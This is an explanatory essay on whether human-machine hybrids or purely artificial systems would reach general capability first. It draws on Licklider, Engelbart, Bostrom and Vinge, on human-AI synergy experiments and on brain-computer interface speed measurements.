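# Human-machine hybrids and purely artificial systems as routes to general capability

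## The two routes and what it would mean for one to arrive first

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), general capability means competence at human level or above across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. The two broad routes people have proposed are to build a machine that does the work by itself and to join a person to a machine so that they do it together. Which route would reach general capability first depends partly on facts about brains and software, and partly on what "first" means.

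A hybrid system is one whose output depends on both a living person's thinking and a machine's computation. A radiologist reading a scan and a program suggesting a diagnosis together form one. A purely artificial system does the task with no person taking part while it runs. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, mentions an early case, Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in plane geometry on an IBM 704, which worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Gelernter wrote the program, but nobody helped it through a proof. Designing a system or writing its training data doesn't count as taking part, because otherwise no machine would be purely artificial.

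Hybrids also differ in how the person and the machine connect. In loose coupling, they communicate through a screen, a keyboard or speech. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect who points at two spots on a hillside on a display and reads off the distance between them. The computer also warns him that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In tight coupling, a device called a brain-computer interface (BCI) reads or stimulates the brain directly. One existing use is to help locked-in patients, who are awake but cannot move or speak, communicate.

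### Where the hybrid idea comes from

In the spring and summer of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, kept a record of his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs, and at one point spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but it suggested a division of labour in which the machine would take over the clerical work, while the person set the goals, framed the hypotheses, judged the results and dealt with improbable situations that no programmer had provided for.

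Licklider distinguished this partnership from two similar arrangements. In the first, "mechanically extended man", the machine only extends a person's arm or eye. In the second, designers tried to automate a system completely and kept people on to do the tasks they had failed to automate. Both count as hybrid systems under the definition above. The difference matters for how long a hybrid lasts, because people kept on for those tasks are needed only until the tasks are automated.

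His wording can mislead a modern reader. He hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but he asked for equipment that would now count as loose coupling: a shared drawing surface, a wall display and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. He also saw that the computers of his day were too fast and too costly to wait on one thinker, so he proposed dividing each machine's time among many users, which spreads the cost but doesn't make any of the users quicker.

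Licklider conceded the distant future to "machines alone" and argued for the hybrid only in the interval before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. So on his account the hybrid comes first in the sense that it makes the main intellectual advances for a while.

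Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, observed that anyone who functions well in modern society is already "considerably 'augmented'" by language, tools, methods and training. He therefore aimed to improve the trained person and the tools as a single system. He divided the system's processes into those that happen entirely inside the person, such as writing a short memo in one's head, those that an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composite processes that draw on both, such as drafting a long memo on paper.

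Engelbart was interested in the boundary between the two domains. To see what a worse connection would do, he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters bigger when they hurried. Engelbart asked how civilisation would have matured if people had never had a handier writing tool. He guessed that record keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have taken quite another form, even though people's brains would have been the same. The case for tight coupling is the reverse, that the same brain might accomplish more with a better connection.

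By 2014 the hybrid was one option among several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that year, a book about intellects that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, which is a higher bar than general capability. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on the book, summarises it, he considered five paths:

- artificial intelligence
- whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a computer model of it
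- biological cognition, meaning the improvement of human brains themselves
- brain-computer interfaces
- networks and organizations

The first two are purely artificial. An emulation might think very much like the person whose brain was scanned, but no living person takes part while it runs. Biological enhancement, such as better nutrition or genetic selection, belongs to neither route because it involves no machine, though cleverer people might build either kind of system sooner. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom called enhancing people first perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, but denied that it would let them keep up with the machines.

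That leaves two kinds of hybrid. Brain-computer interfaces are the tightly coupled kind, and Bostrom thought them unlikely to produce superintelligence. Networks of people become the loosely coupled kind once computers do part of their thinking. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, the same group's notes on the remaining paths, one reader claimed that a team of people with better and better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The two readers could agree on every fact about such a team and still disagree about whether the hybrid or the purely artificial route had arrived first.

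### Why "human level first" needs a harder target

A person with a pocket calculator is a hybrid system. Together they can do everything the person could do alone, plus fast long division, so the hybrid already has human-level competence. By that test, the hybrid route finished long ago, and Engelbart would say centuries ago. A stricter test, such as a specialist's competence in each field, makes little difference. No one person is a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a topologist, but a large university with its computers has all three.

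So a claim that hybrids get there first has to name something harder, and there are at least three candidates.

The easiest target is for a hybrid to outperform an unaided person. Engelbart aimed for this, wanting a system that would show more of what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could. A harder target is to outperform a machine working alone. Licklider expected the partnership to do both, thinking as no brain had ever thought and processing data in ways that the machines of his time did not approach.

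A hybrid counts as a separate route to general capability only if the person and machine together outperform the machine alone. If the machine would score just as well without the person, a purely artificial system reaches general capability at the same time as the hybrid. The hybrid arrives first only if, for some period, the pair has general capability and the machine alone does not.

The third target is to match the machine at its own speed and cost. In an invented example, a machine gets 90% of cases right and takes one second for each. With a person checking, accuracy rises to 92%, but each case takes a minute. In an hour, the machine alone gets 3,240 cases right and the hybrid gets about 55. For one dangerous diagnosis, most people would wait the minute. For a research programme that runs millions of small trials, the two extra percentage points matter very little, and the hybrid falls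 behind despite being more accurate.

No single one of these targets is correct for every purpose. Where law or ethics forbids full automation, the practical test is whether the hybrid beats the unaided person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points to radiology and bail decisions, where rare mistakes can be extremely harmful. A hospital or court might reasonably keep people involved even if AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided that the people catch some of those mistakes. In a contest between routes to general capability, though, the hybrid has a lead only if it beats the machine alone, and the value of that lead depends on speed and cost.

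### Augmentation, synergy and the AI-alone arm

Researchers who study people working with AI call it augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they also do better than the machine alone.

Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of questions correctly, an AI alone answers 90%, and the two together answer 80%. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than the person alone, but it is not synergy, because the pair does worse than the AI alone. Out of a hundred questions, the AI's help cuts the person's mistakes from 30 to 20, while the person's help doubles the AI's mistakes from 10 to 20.

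Real results fall on both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | augmentation only |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | synergy |

(Engelbart used "synergism" too, but in a dictionary sense: a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. The modern test asks only whether the pair beats its better member.)

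To check for synergy, an experimenter needs an AI-alone arm, in which the AI does the task without a person. In the earlier example, the person improves from 70% to 80% when working with the AI. The pair shows synergy if the AI alone would have scored 60%, but the person is holding the AI back if it would have scored 90%. An experiment that measures only the person and the pair cannot distinguish these cases.

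Most researchers don't test the AI alone. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only papers that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, dropped that requirement when they gathered newer experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 measured effects. Only 171 of these, about one in eleven, included a measurement of the AI alone, and they warn that the experiments behind them may differ systematically from the rest. There is therefore much less evidence on whether people improve the AI's results than on whether AI helps people.

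### Reading the two units of measurement

One experimenter scores essays out of ten and another counts correct diagnoses. To pool such results, researchers convert each one into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. A common form of the calculation is

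g = (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

where N is the number of participants in the two groups together. In the example above, let scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and put twenty participants in each group. The pair's lead over the person is 10 points, or one standard deviation, and the correction brings it down to g = 0.98. Against the AI alone, with the same spread and the same number of scores, g is −0.98. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group ahead of about 69% of the other group.

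Researchers can compute g for completion time as easily as for accuracy, flipping the sign so that a positive number always means better. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that, for practical decisions, a gain in speed is still not equivalent to a gain in accuracy or creative quality. A pooled g can mix the second target with part of the third, so a reader has to check what each experimenter measured.

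Engineers measure the speed of the connection between a person and a machine in bits per second. A bit is the amount of information that settles one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one symbol out of 32 takes five bits, because halving 32 five times leaves one. Someone who picks one of these symbols every second without error sends five bits per second.

Errors lower the figure, and by more than one might guess, since the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong. For N equally likely symbols, a chance P of getting each one right, and errors spread evenly over the other symbols, the information per symbol is

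log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

The information transfer rate of an interface is the number of bits per second that get through after accounting for errors. With 32 symbols, each selection carries 5 bits if there are no errors and about 4.0 bits at 90% accuracy, so errors in a tenth of the symbols lose a fifth of the information. A yes-or-no signal that is right half the time carries zero bits, the same as a coin toss. The rate measures how fast a person's contribution reaches the machine but not its quality, so a very fast link could carry bad advice.

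The kinds of evidence that bear on the two routes line up with the targets roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Target it tests |
|---|---|
| Experiments that compare people using AI with people alone | Beating the unaided person |
| Experiments with an AI-alone arm | Beating the machine alone |
| Mathematical results on combining two judgements | When beating the machine alone is possible |
| The record of fields, such as chess, where machines overtook people | How long a pair can go on beating the machine alone |
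| Information transfer rates of brain-computer interfaces, and measurements of the brain's own speed | Matching the machine's speed |
| Time and money spent per task, with and without a person | Matching the machine's speed and cost |

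## The argument that a hybrid can never fall behind its machine part

A hybrid includes an AI, and the person in it can always accept the AI's answer. It seems to follow that a hybrid can always do at least as well as its AI, and that improving the AI also improves the hybrid. If so, AI working alone might match hybrids but could never outperform them.

To put this more carefully, suppose that a person and an AI each propose an answer to a question. A policy is a rule that turns the two proposals, and whatever else the person can see, into a final answer. One policy is to use the person's answer every time. Another is to use the AI's answer every time, and there are countless mixtures, such as using the AI's answer unless the patient is a small child. Write V(π) for the average score of policy π. The best policy can't score lower than either of the two simple ones, because both are among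 the policies to choose from:

max V(π) ≥ max { V(always the person), V(always the AI) }

The maximum on the left runs over all policies. Once the AI is better than the person, any further improvement in the AI raises the hybrid's guaranteed minimum by the same amount.

Decision theorists have long used this reasoning to show that a rational person should never turn down free information. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's explanation: "the person is free to ignore the observation". I. J. Good, another statistician, published a short proof in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out. Let k stand for what the person might learn, and let f(j, k) be the value of doing j when the result is k, weighted by the probability of k. Then

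Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the person learns k before picking the best act, while on the right they have to pick a single act for all values of k. The two sides are equal if the same act is best for every k, in which case the information is worth nothing. Good required that the cost of collecting and using the information be negligible.

The inequality supports the claim that a hybrid can keep up with its AI, but not the stronger claim that every advance in AI makes the best hybrid better. Suppose a person can answer questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test and an AI can answer questions 5 to 10. If the person always knows whose answer to take, the pair gets all ten. Now suppose the AI is replaced with one that can answer questions 1 to 8. The AI's score rises from six to eight, but the pair's falls from ten to eight, because neither can answer questions 9 and 10. The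 pair could get ten again by keeping the old AI as well, but the two AIs would then cover all ten questions without the person.

### Three advocates of the hybrid

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the hybrid path, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely "a much easier road" to it than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building up from ourselves should be easier than first working out what we are and then building machines that are all of those things. He thought that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

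Vinge wanted researchers to study human-computer partnerships more seriously. He proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, and giving people displays and controls to steer a computer's search through problems that programmers normally leave to the machine. He also complained that decision-support programs were too much like oracles, and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user.

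Vinge's argument is about which route is easier to start on, not who stays ahead. It is also dated in one respect, because the developers of large language models trained them on enormous amounts of text and largely skipped the step he expected to be hard, working out what people are.

The reader in *SRG 4* who saw no upper limit for people with better and better weak AI was closer to the inequality. That reader was answering the claim that organisations probably can't become much more intelligent than they already are, and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of doing so. If an organisation can absorb each new AI as it comes out, it is no longer bound by the limits of its human members. The reader also hoped that such organisations could keep AI development under control.

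Alice Albrecht, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, expected nearly the opposite. In *The Case for Cyborgs* (2024), she accepted that language models had tended to improve with more computing power and data, but believed that they would soon plateau. If they did, she proposed integrating people and machines more closely as the path to superintelligence. Her company, re:collect, was trying to augment human intelligence with AI.

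More than two and a half years later, AI has not plateaued, and systems have kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026. This doesn't refute Albrecht's proposal, which was conditional on a plateau, but the condition has not been met. If AI had levelled off, the hybrid would have had a lasting advantage, because people would have kept supplying whatever the machines lacked. The containment argument doesn't depend on a plateau, but its weakness is that it gives no reason to expect the person to still be contributing anything.

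### Knowing when to defer

The inequality shows that a best policy exists, but the person still has to find it, which is hard even for someone who judges their own reliability perfectly.

Here is an invented example with 120 patients. A doctor and a program each estimate the probability that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | all ill |
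| 10 | 90% | 40% | all healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | all healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 ill, 2 healthy |

Both are calibrated, meaning that of the patients to whom either gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% are ill, and likewise for 40%. If each calls a patient ill whenever the estimate is above 50%, each gets 102 patients right, or 85%. If they work together by trusting whichever of them is more confident, they get only 92 right, or 77%, which is worse than either alone. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. Answering "healthy" whenever they disagree would get 112 right, or 93%, but nobody could discover that rule from the estimates alone, without a record of how the two have behaved together on past patients.

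Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated estimates into a yes or no will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party. The one exception is that the rule can switch to the other party when that party is completely certain. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far off in the cases where the parties disagree. One safe arrangement is therefore for the AI to decide and the person to overrule it only on errors that are beyond doubt, or the other way round.

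A person who always accepts the AI's answer benefits from a new AI as soon as it arrives. But if the person has learned when to overrule the old AI, that knowledge may not carry over, because the new AI will make different mistakes. The person's corrections may do harm until someone has built up a record of the new AI's mistakes.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the inequality to measure the results of experiments. The baseline is its right-hand side, the better of always following the person and always following the AI. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two recommendations case by case, making the best use of the available information. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that this kind of collaboration can add. People fall short of the benchmark partly by following the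 AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and partly by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. In the example above, trusting the more confident party means following the program in half of the disagreements. That is the right proportion, but the program is followed in the wrong cases, so the whole loss is discrimination loss.

When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, they found that always following the AI beat the participants in almost every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker gained only a little from having the participants' judgements as well. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law-school admission test, the human-AI teams beat the baseline but captured only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI somewhat too much,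 but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a general instruction to trust the AI less would have done little for them.

### Time and the connection

Good's condition about cost still applies when the machine is fast, because a person needs time to read its answers. Suppose that by reading the AI's answers and correcting some of them, a person adds an average of g points per question to the score, and that the time spent reading is equivalent to losing c points per question. The hybrid beats the AI only if g is greater than c. As the AI improves, g tends to shrink because there are fewer mistakes to catch, while c stays the same or grows with the length of the answers. A person who doesn't read the answers avoids this loss but can't correct anything.

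Free information can also do harm when other people react to it. Wheeler describes a two-player game in which each player gets a payoff of 2 if neither knows a certain fact. If one player learns the fact, and the other knows that she has learned it, he changes his play to protect himself and she gets at most 1.5. Ignoring what she knows doesn't help, since he won't believe that she is ignoring it. A negotiator whose rivals know that she has consulted an AI might be in the same position, but so might an AI negotiating by itself, so this exception doesn't favour either route.

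The connection also has to carry the information the person needs to judge the machine's answers. Accepting or rejecting an answer takes only one bit, which any keyboard can carry, but deciding which to do may take far more. If an AI produces a 300-page proof, the person needs to take in a good part of it to judge it properly. A faster link might help. Vinge suggested that plugging into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, provided that engineers knew the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought it would be vastly more difficult to add a fast channel to those the brain already has.

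### What is left if the assumptions hold

Even if the person knows when to defer, deferring takes no time, and the connection is good enough, the inequality implies only that the best hybrid is at least as good as the AI. They are equally good whenever the best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time.

If the person always defers to the AI, the system is guaranteed to keep up with the AI, but it is hard to call a hybrid. Its output no longer depends on the person's thinking, so the person is only an observer. The person can still make a difference safely by overruling the AI only on errors that are beyond doubt. Without a record of how the two have behaved together, any other policy that lets the person affect the output might do better or worse than the AI alone.

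The 2014 exchange in *SRG 4* ran into the same difficulty. One reply to the case for the hybrid was that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. The argument for the hybrid then became that an AI alone would have huge deficits in several fields, whereas a human master with an AI servant would not be below human level in any. The rejoinder was that, although the superintelligent part would come mainly from the AI, it would never come into action without human initiative and creativity.

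This argument is good while the machine still has deficits, because a person who makes up for them makes the hybrid strictly more capable than the machine alone. Once those deficits are gone, the only remaining reason to expect the hybrid to be better is the appeal to initiative. But if initiative means choosing a goal at the start, a person can do that for a purely artificial system too, as with Gelernter's geometry program.

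*Tight Coupling*, an undated blog post, responds to the objection that a person would only limit a powerful AI. It argues that people contribute a grounding in reality, coherent goals over time, and legal and social standing. The first two are abilities that a machine might acquire. Legal standing is different because a court could require a human signature however good the machine becomes, but that requirement would give the hybrid permission to act without making it more capable.

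### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, reject the idea that enhanced people could keep pace with AI. In the book's online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T Ford. They grant that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would manage to build one before or around the time racing cars appeared, even by starting up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

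The analogy is a reply to the tightly coupled hybrid. It assumes that the engine has to work through the horse's body, so engineers must solve every problem of the engine and then all the problems of joining it to a horse. A hybrid that always defers to its machine part is more like a horse riding in a trailer, which only has to arrive when the car does.

It also assumes that the horse and the car compete on a single scale, and that the horse contributes nothing the car lacks. But a person sometimes has useful advice for an AI, and where the two make different mistakes, a pair can beat its machine without any surgery. Another reader in the *SRG 4* discussion also used horses to make this point. A soldier on a horse was a great military advance, even though he needed no physical interface with the animal's brain. In that comparison, the person is the rider and the machine is the horse.

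The Model T replaced the horse but kept a human driver, so whether the analogy applies to people depends on whether their position is more like the horse's or the driver's. For a while, it may be more like the driver's. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a later stage, when an AI can do whatever an enhanced person can do, ten thousand times faster and on a million computers at once. A person would add little to such an AI. Their analogy is therefore a much stronger argument about keeping up with superintelligence than about which route will reach general capability first.

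### How AI progress reaches a hybrid

An advance in AI can reach a hybrid in at least three ways, which differ a good deal in speed.

- **A better assistant.** When a developer releases a stronger model, a person at a keyboard can use it the same day. Anyone building a purely artificial system on the same model gets it that day too.
- **A better decoder.** A brain-computer interface needs software to translate recorded brain signals into words or commands. Better machine learning can get more out of the same electrodes, and a machine working alone has no use for this gain.
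- **Faster neurotechnology research.** AI might help researchers to design implants or to work out how brains store what they know. This is probably the slowest way, because engineers still have to test implants in living people, who heal and learn at the usual rate.

Research on hybrids can also advance AI. Vinge expected work on amplifying human intelligence and work on AI to help each other. More worryingly, hybrid research might help purely artificial systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in a footnote that if scientists began to decode the format in which brains hold thoughts and experience, the half-understood results might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish the job.

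The brain stays fixed as the machine improves. A better assistant doesn't change its owner's reading speed, memory or waking hours, and a better decoder only reads existing brain activity more accurately. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for a growing share of the time each task takes. Only neurotechnology could change the brain itself, and it would have to do more than widen the connection between brain and machine, since Bostrom, as *SRG 4* summarises him, thought the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

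## Getting information out of the brain

Almost all measurements of how fast a brain-computer interface can carry information out of the brain come from people with paralysis. Many of them have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and for them an implant can restore a lost means of communication. An implant is useful in a hybrid with a healthy person only if it works better than the mouse, keyboard and voice that person already has.

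### From electrode to sentence

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode close enough to a neuron picks up its spikes. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a human hair, according to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’*. Most teams put their electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Someone whose muscles no longer respond can still try to move a finger, and the attempt produces spikes there.

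Software first reduces the recorded voltages to features, usually the number of spikes at each electrode in successive slices of a few milliseconds and the strength of the signal in the frequency band where spikes show up. A decoder, usually a neural network, then estimates from these features what the person was trying to do. To train it, researchers ask the participant to attempt preselected movements or sentences, so that they know which features go with which intention. A cursor decoder produces a direction, a speed and a click, while a text decoder produces a probability for each letter or speech sound.

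BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals that has tested implants in people since 2004, built a typing system this way. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, the participant looks at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard on which each key stands for one finger moving up, moving down or curling. Ten fingers with three movements each make 30 possible keystrokes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*.

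The last step for text is a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is. A team at the University of California, Davis used several in a speech system for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech had become unintelligible. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, a summary on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, one model proposed the 100 most likely sentences for each decoded sequence. The researchers ranked these sentences by combining the probabilities from the decoder, that model and OPT, a large language model. A speech synthesiser, which they had adapted to recordings of Harrell's old voice, read the top-ranked sentence aloud.

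Suppose someone tries to say "a cup of tea", but the brain signals favour "key" over "tea" by three to two. The two words differ only in their first sound. If the language model rates "tea" a hundred times as likely as "key" after "a cup of", the combined odds are 200 to 3 in favour of "tea", and the system prints the right word.

This works because people mostly say predictable things. A scientist dictating an odd new idea gets less help, and the language model may replace an unexpected word with a familiar one. That is a drawback for a hybrid, since the unexpected words may be the person's most useful contribution.

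### What better machine learning added

A decoder gradually stops fitting the brain it was trained on, because electrodes shift slightly and the recorded activity changes from day to day. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders, according to the Polish technology site CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company reported that, to reduce this time, it had pretrained encoders, networks that turn noisy signals into steadier features, on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, much of it without any note of what the person was trying to do. Some participants then needed only ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder from about 20 months earlier still worked.

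Speed improved much less than convenience. Six participants set personal records for controlling a cursor, and one reached 11.32 bits per second, 9% above Neuralink's earlier record of 10.39. The company also tried a cursor that jumps straight to the target the decoder selects, which saves the time an ordinary cursor takes to cross the screen.

The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that in another experiment, engineers moved a model from one participant to another and left 99% of its weights unchanged. The model still did better than the second participant's existing decoder. If that holds for more people, new users could benefit from other people's recordings instead of starting from nothing, but one transfer between two people is weak evidence.

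Speech decoding has improved more. The first decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. By 2023 a system used by a woman with ALS had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but it got about a quarter of her words wrong. Harrell's system had a vocabulary of the same size and eventually got 2.5% wrong. He and the woman had different implants and different brains, so software doesn't account for all of the difference.

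Harrell's progress is a cleaner comparison because all the results come from one man. In his first training session, the system reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. In the second, after another 1.4 hours of training data, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to Yehya, writing for UC Davis. It reached 97.5% by the last session of the 2024 study, and in a later study of his use at home it exceeded 99% in structured tests. Better software, more data and practice probably account for most of the improvement.

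Researchers are also merging the separate decoding steps. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, start with an encoder pretrained on recordings from more than one species and train the whole path from brain signal to sentence together. Meta has fine-tuned large language models on brain recordings made without surgery. Nine volunteers each typed for ten hours, producing about 22,000 sentences in all, while a magnetoencephalography scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields from outside the head. But they typed on real keyboards, which already captured the text. Meta also had AI agents look for improvements to the decoding software, so AI is already speeding up some software research on brain-computer interfaces.

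### Counting the bits in a cursor

To measure a cursor in bits per second, researchers show the participant a grid of targets and ask for one after another. If there are N targets, the usual formula is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time

The formula treats the grid like a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting, which leaves N − 1 keys for content. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, because the person would have to use another selection to delete the error. If wrong selections outnumber correct ones, the rate counts as zero.

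If someone using a grid of 36 targets makes 60 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in a minute, the grid formula subtracts the wrong selections from the correct ones, leaving 56. It counts each of these as log₂35, or about 5.13 bits, so the rate is 5.13 × 56 / 60, or about 4.8 bits per second. The general formula for the information transfer rate also gives about 4.8. The two differ more when errors are common. If half of the 64 selections were wrong, the grid formula would give zero and the general one about 1.7 bits per second, because selections that are right half the time still narrow down what the person meant.

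The same bit rate can describe different performances. A rate of 11.32 bits per second means about 132 net correct selections a minute on a grid of 36 targets, but about 66 on a grid of 1,225 much smaller targets. Laboratories also use different tasks and count in different ways, so CHIP warns against comparing Neuralink's record indiscriminately with other experiments.

### Turning words into bits

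Researchers measure the speed of text systems in words per minute, and converting this to bits depends on how much information a character carries. By the usual convention a word is five characters, so BrainGate's best typing speed of 22 words per minute is 110 characters per minute, or 1.83 per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂27, or about 4.75 bits, and the typist would send 8.7 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a good guesser who knows the preceding text needs only about one more bit to identify each character. On that basis the typist sends 1.8 bits per second.

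| Words per minute | At 1 bit per character | At 4.75 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.8 bits per second | 9 bits per second |
| 50 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 75 | 6.3 | 30 |
| 140 | 11.7 | 55 |

In the right-hand column, the person's output includes letters that a language model could have filled in by itself. For a system with a language model, the left-hand column better shows how much information comes from the brain.

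Both columns show why a mixed comparison can mislead. Seventy-five words per minute looks three times as fast as a good mouse user at 10 bits per second if each character counts as 4.75 bits, but slower than the mouse if each counts as one bit. Neither comparison helps much in judging which of the two is more useful for writing a letter.

Ordinary speech has the same problem. Scientists estimate that people convey around 40 bits per second in conversation, whatever language they speak, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). If conversation runs at 140 words per minute, that is about 3.4 bits per character, which lies between the two columns. At the same number of bits per character, 75 words per minute would carry about 21 bits per second. It is safest to compare an implant with a voice in words per minute, with error rates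 alongside, because this requires no assumption about bits.

### What people with implants have achieved

| System | Participants behind the figure | Speed | Words wrong | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 2017 | 3 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second | – | Stanford researchers |
| Speech, 2023 | 1 | 62 words per minute | about 24% | Stanford researchers |
| Speech, 2024 | 1 | 31.6 words per minute | 2.5% | UC Davis researchers |
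| Cursor, January 2026 | several of 21 | 8 to over 10 bits per second | – | Neuralink |
| Finger typing, January 2026 | some of 21 | up to 40 words per minute | not given | Neuralink |
| Finger typing, March 2026 | 2 | up to 22 words per minute | 1.6% | BrainGate researchers |
| Speech at home, June 2026 | 1 | 56 words per minute | under 1% in tests | UC Davis researchers and colleagues |
| Cursor, October 2026 | 1 | 11.32 bits per second | – | Neuralink |
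| Speech, October 2026 | 1 | 75 words per minute | 5.8% | Neuralink |

The 2017 figures cited in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* come from a published clinical study of implants wired to equipment outside the head. The fastest of the three participants was four times as fast as the previous record. Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits entirely inside the body, which makes everyday use much easier. One Neuralink participant, a medical student, uses his for up to 17 hours a day, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

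Neuralink's January 2026 report gave 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several participants reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week, so an implant can now be about as good as a mouse for pointing. Both this comparison and the claim that 11.32 bits per second is faster than most able-bodied people can manage come from the company. To confirm either, an independent laboratory would need to test patients and able-bodied volunteers on the same grid.

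The two typing results are hard to rank. Neuralink's participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, with ten letters assigned to ten fingers, according to Tesla Mag (2026), a French enthusiast site that follows the company's announcements. Neither Tesla Mag nor Tesla North gives an error rate, and frequent errors would make that speed much less useful. BrainGate's result is slower, but it appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* with a word error rate of 1.6%, which Brown University compares to able-bodied typing.

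The two participants in the BrainGate study calibrated the system with as few as 30 sentences and used it where they lived. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, while the other could not speak and typed more slowly. An earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters per minute, so the new record of 110 is a 22% gain over several years. An ordinary able-bodied typist types roughly 50 words per minute, more than twice as fast as the BrainGate record.

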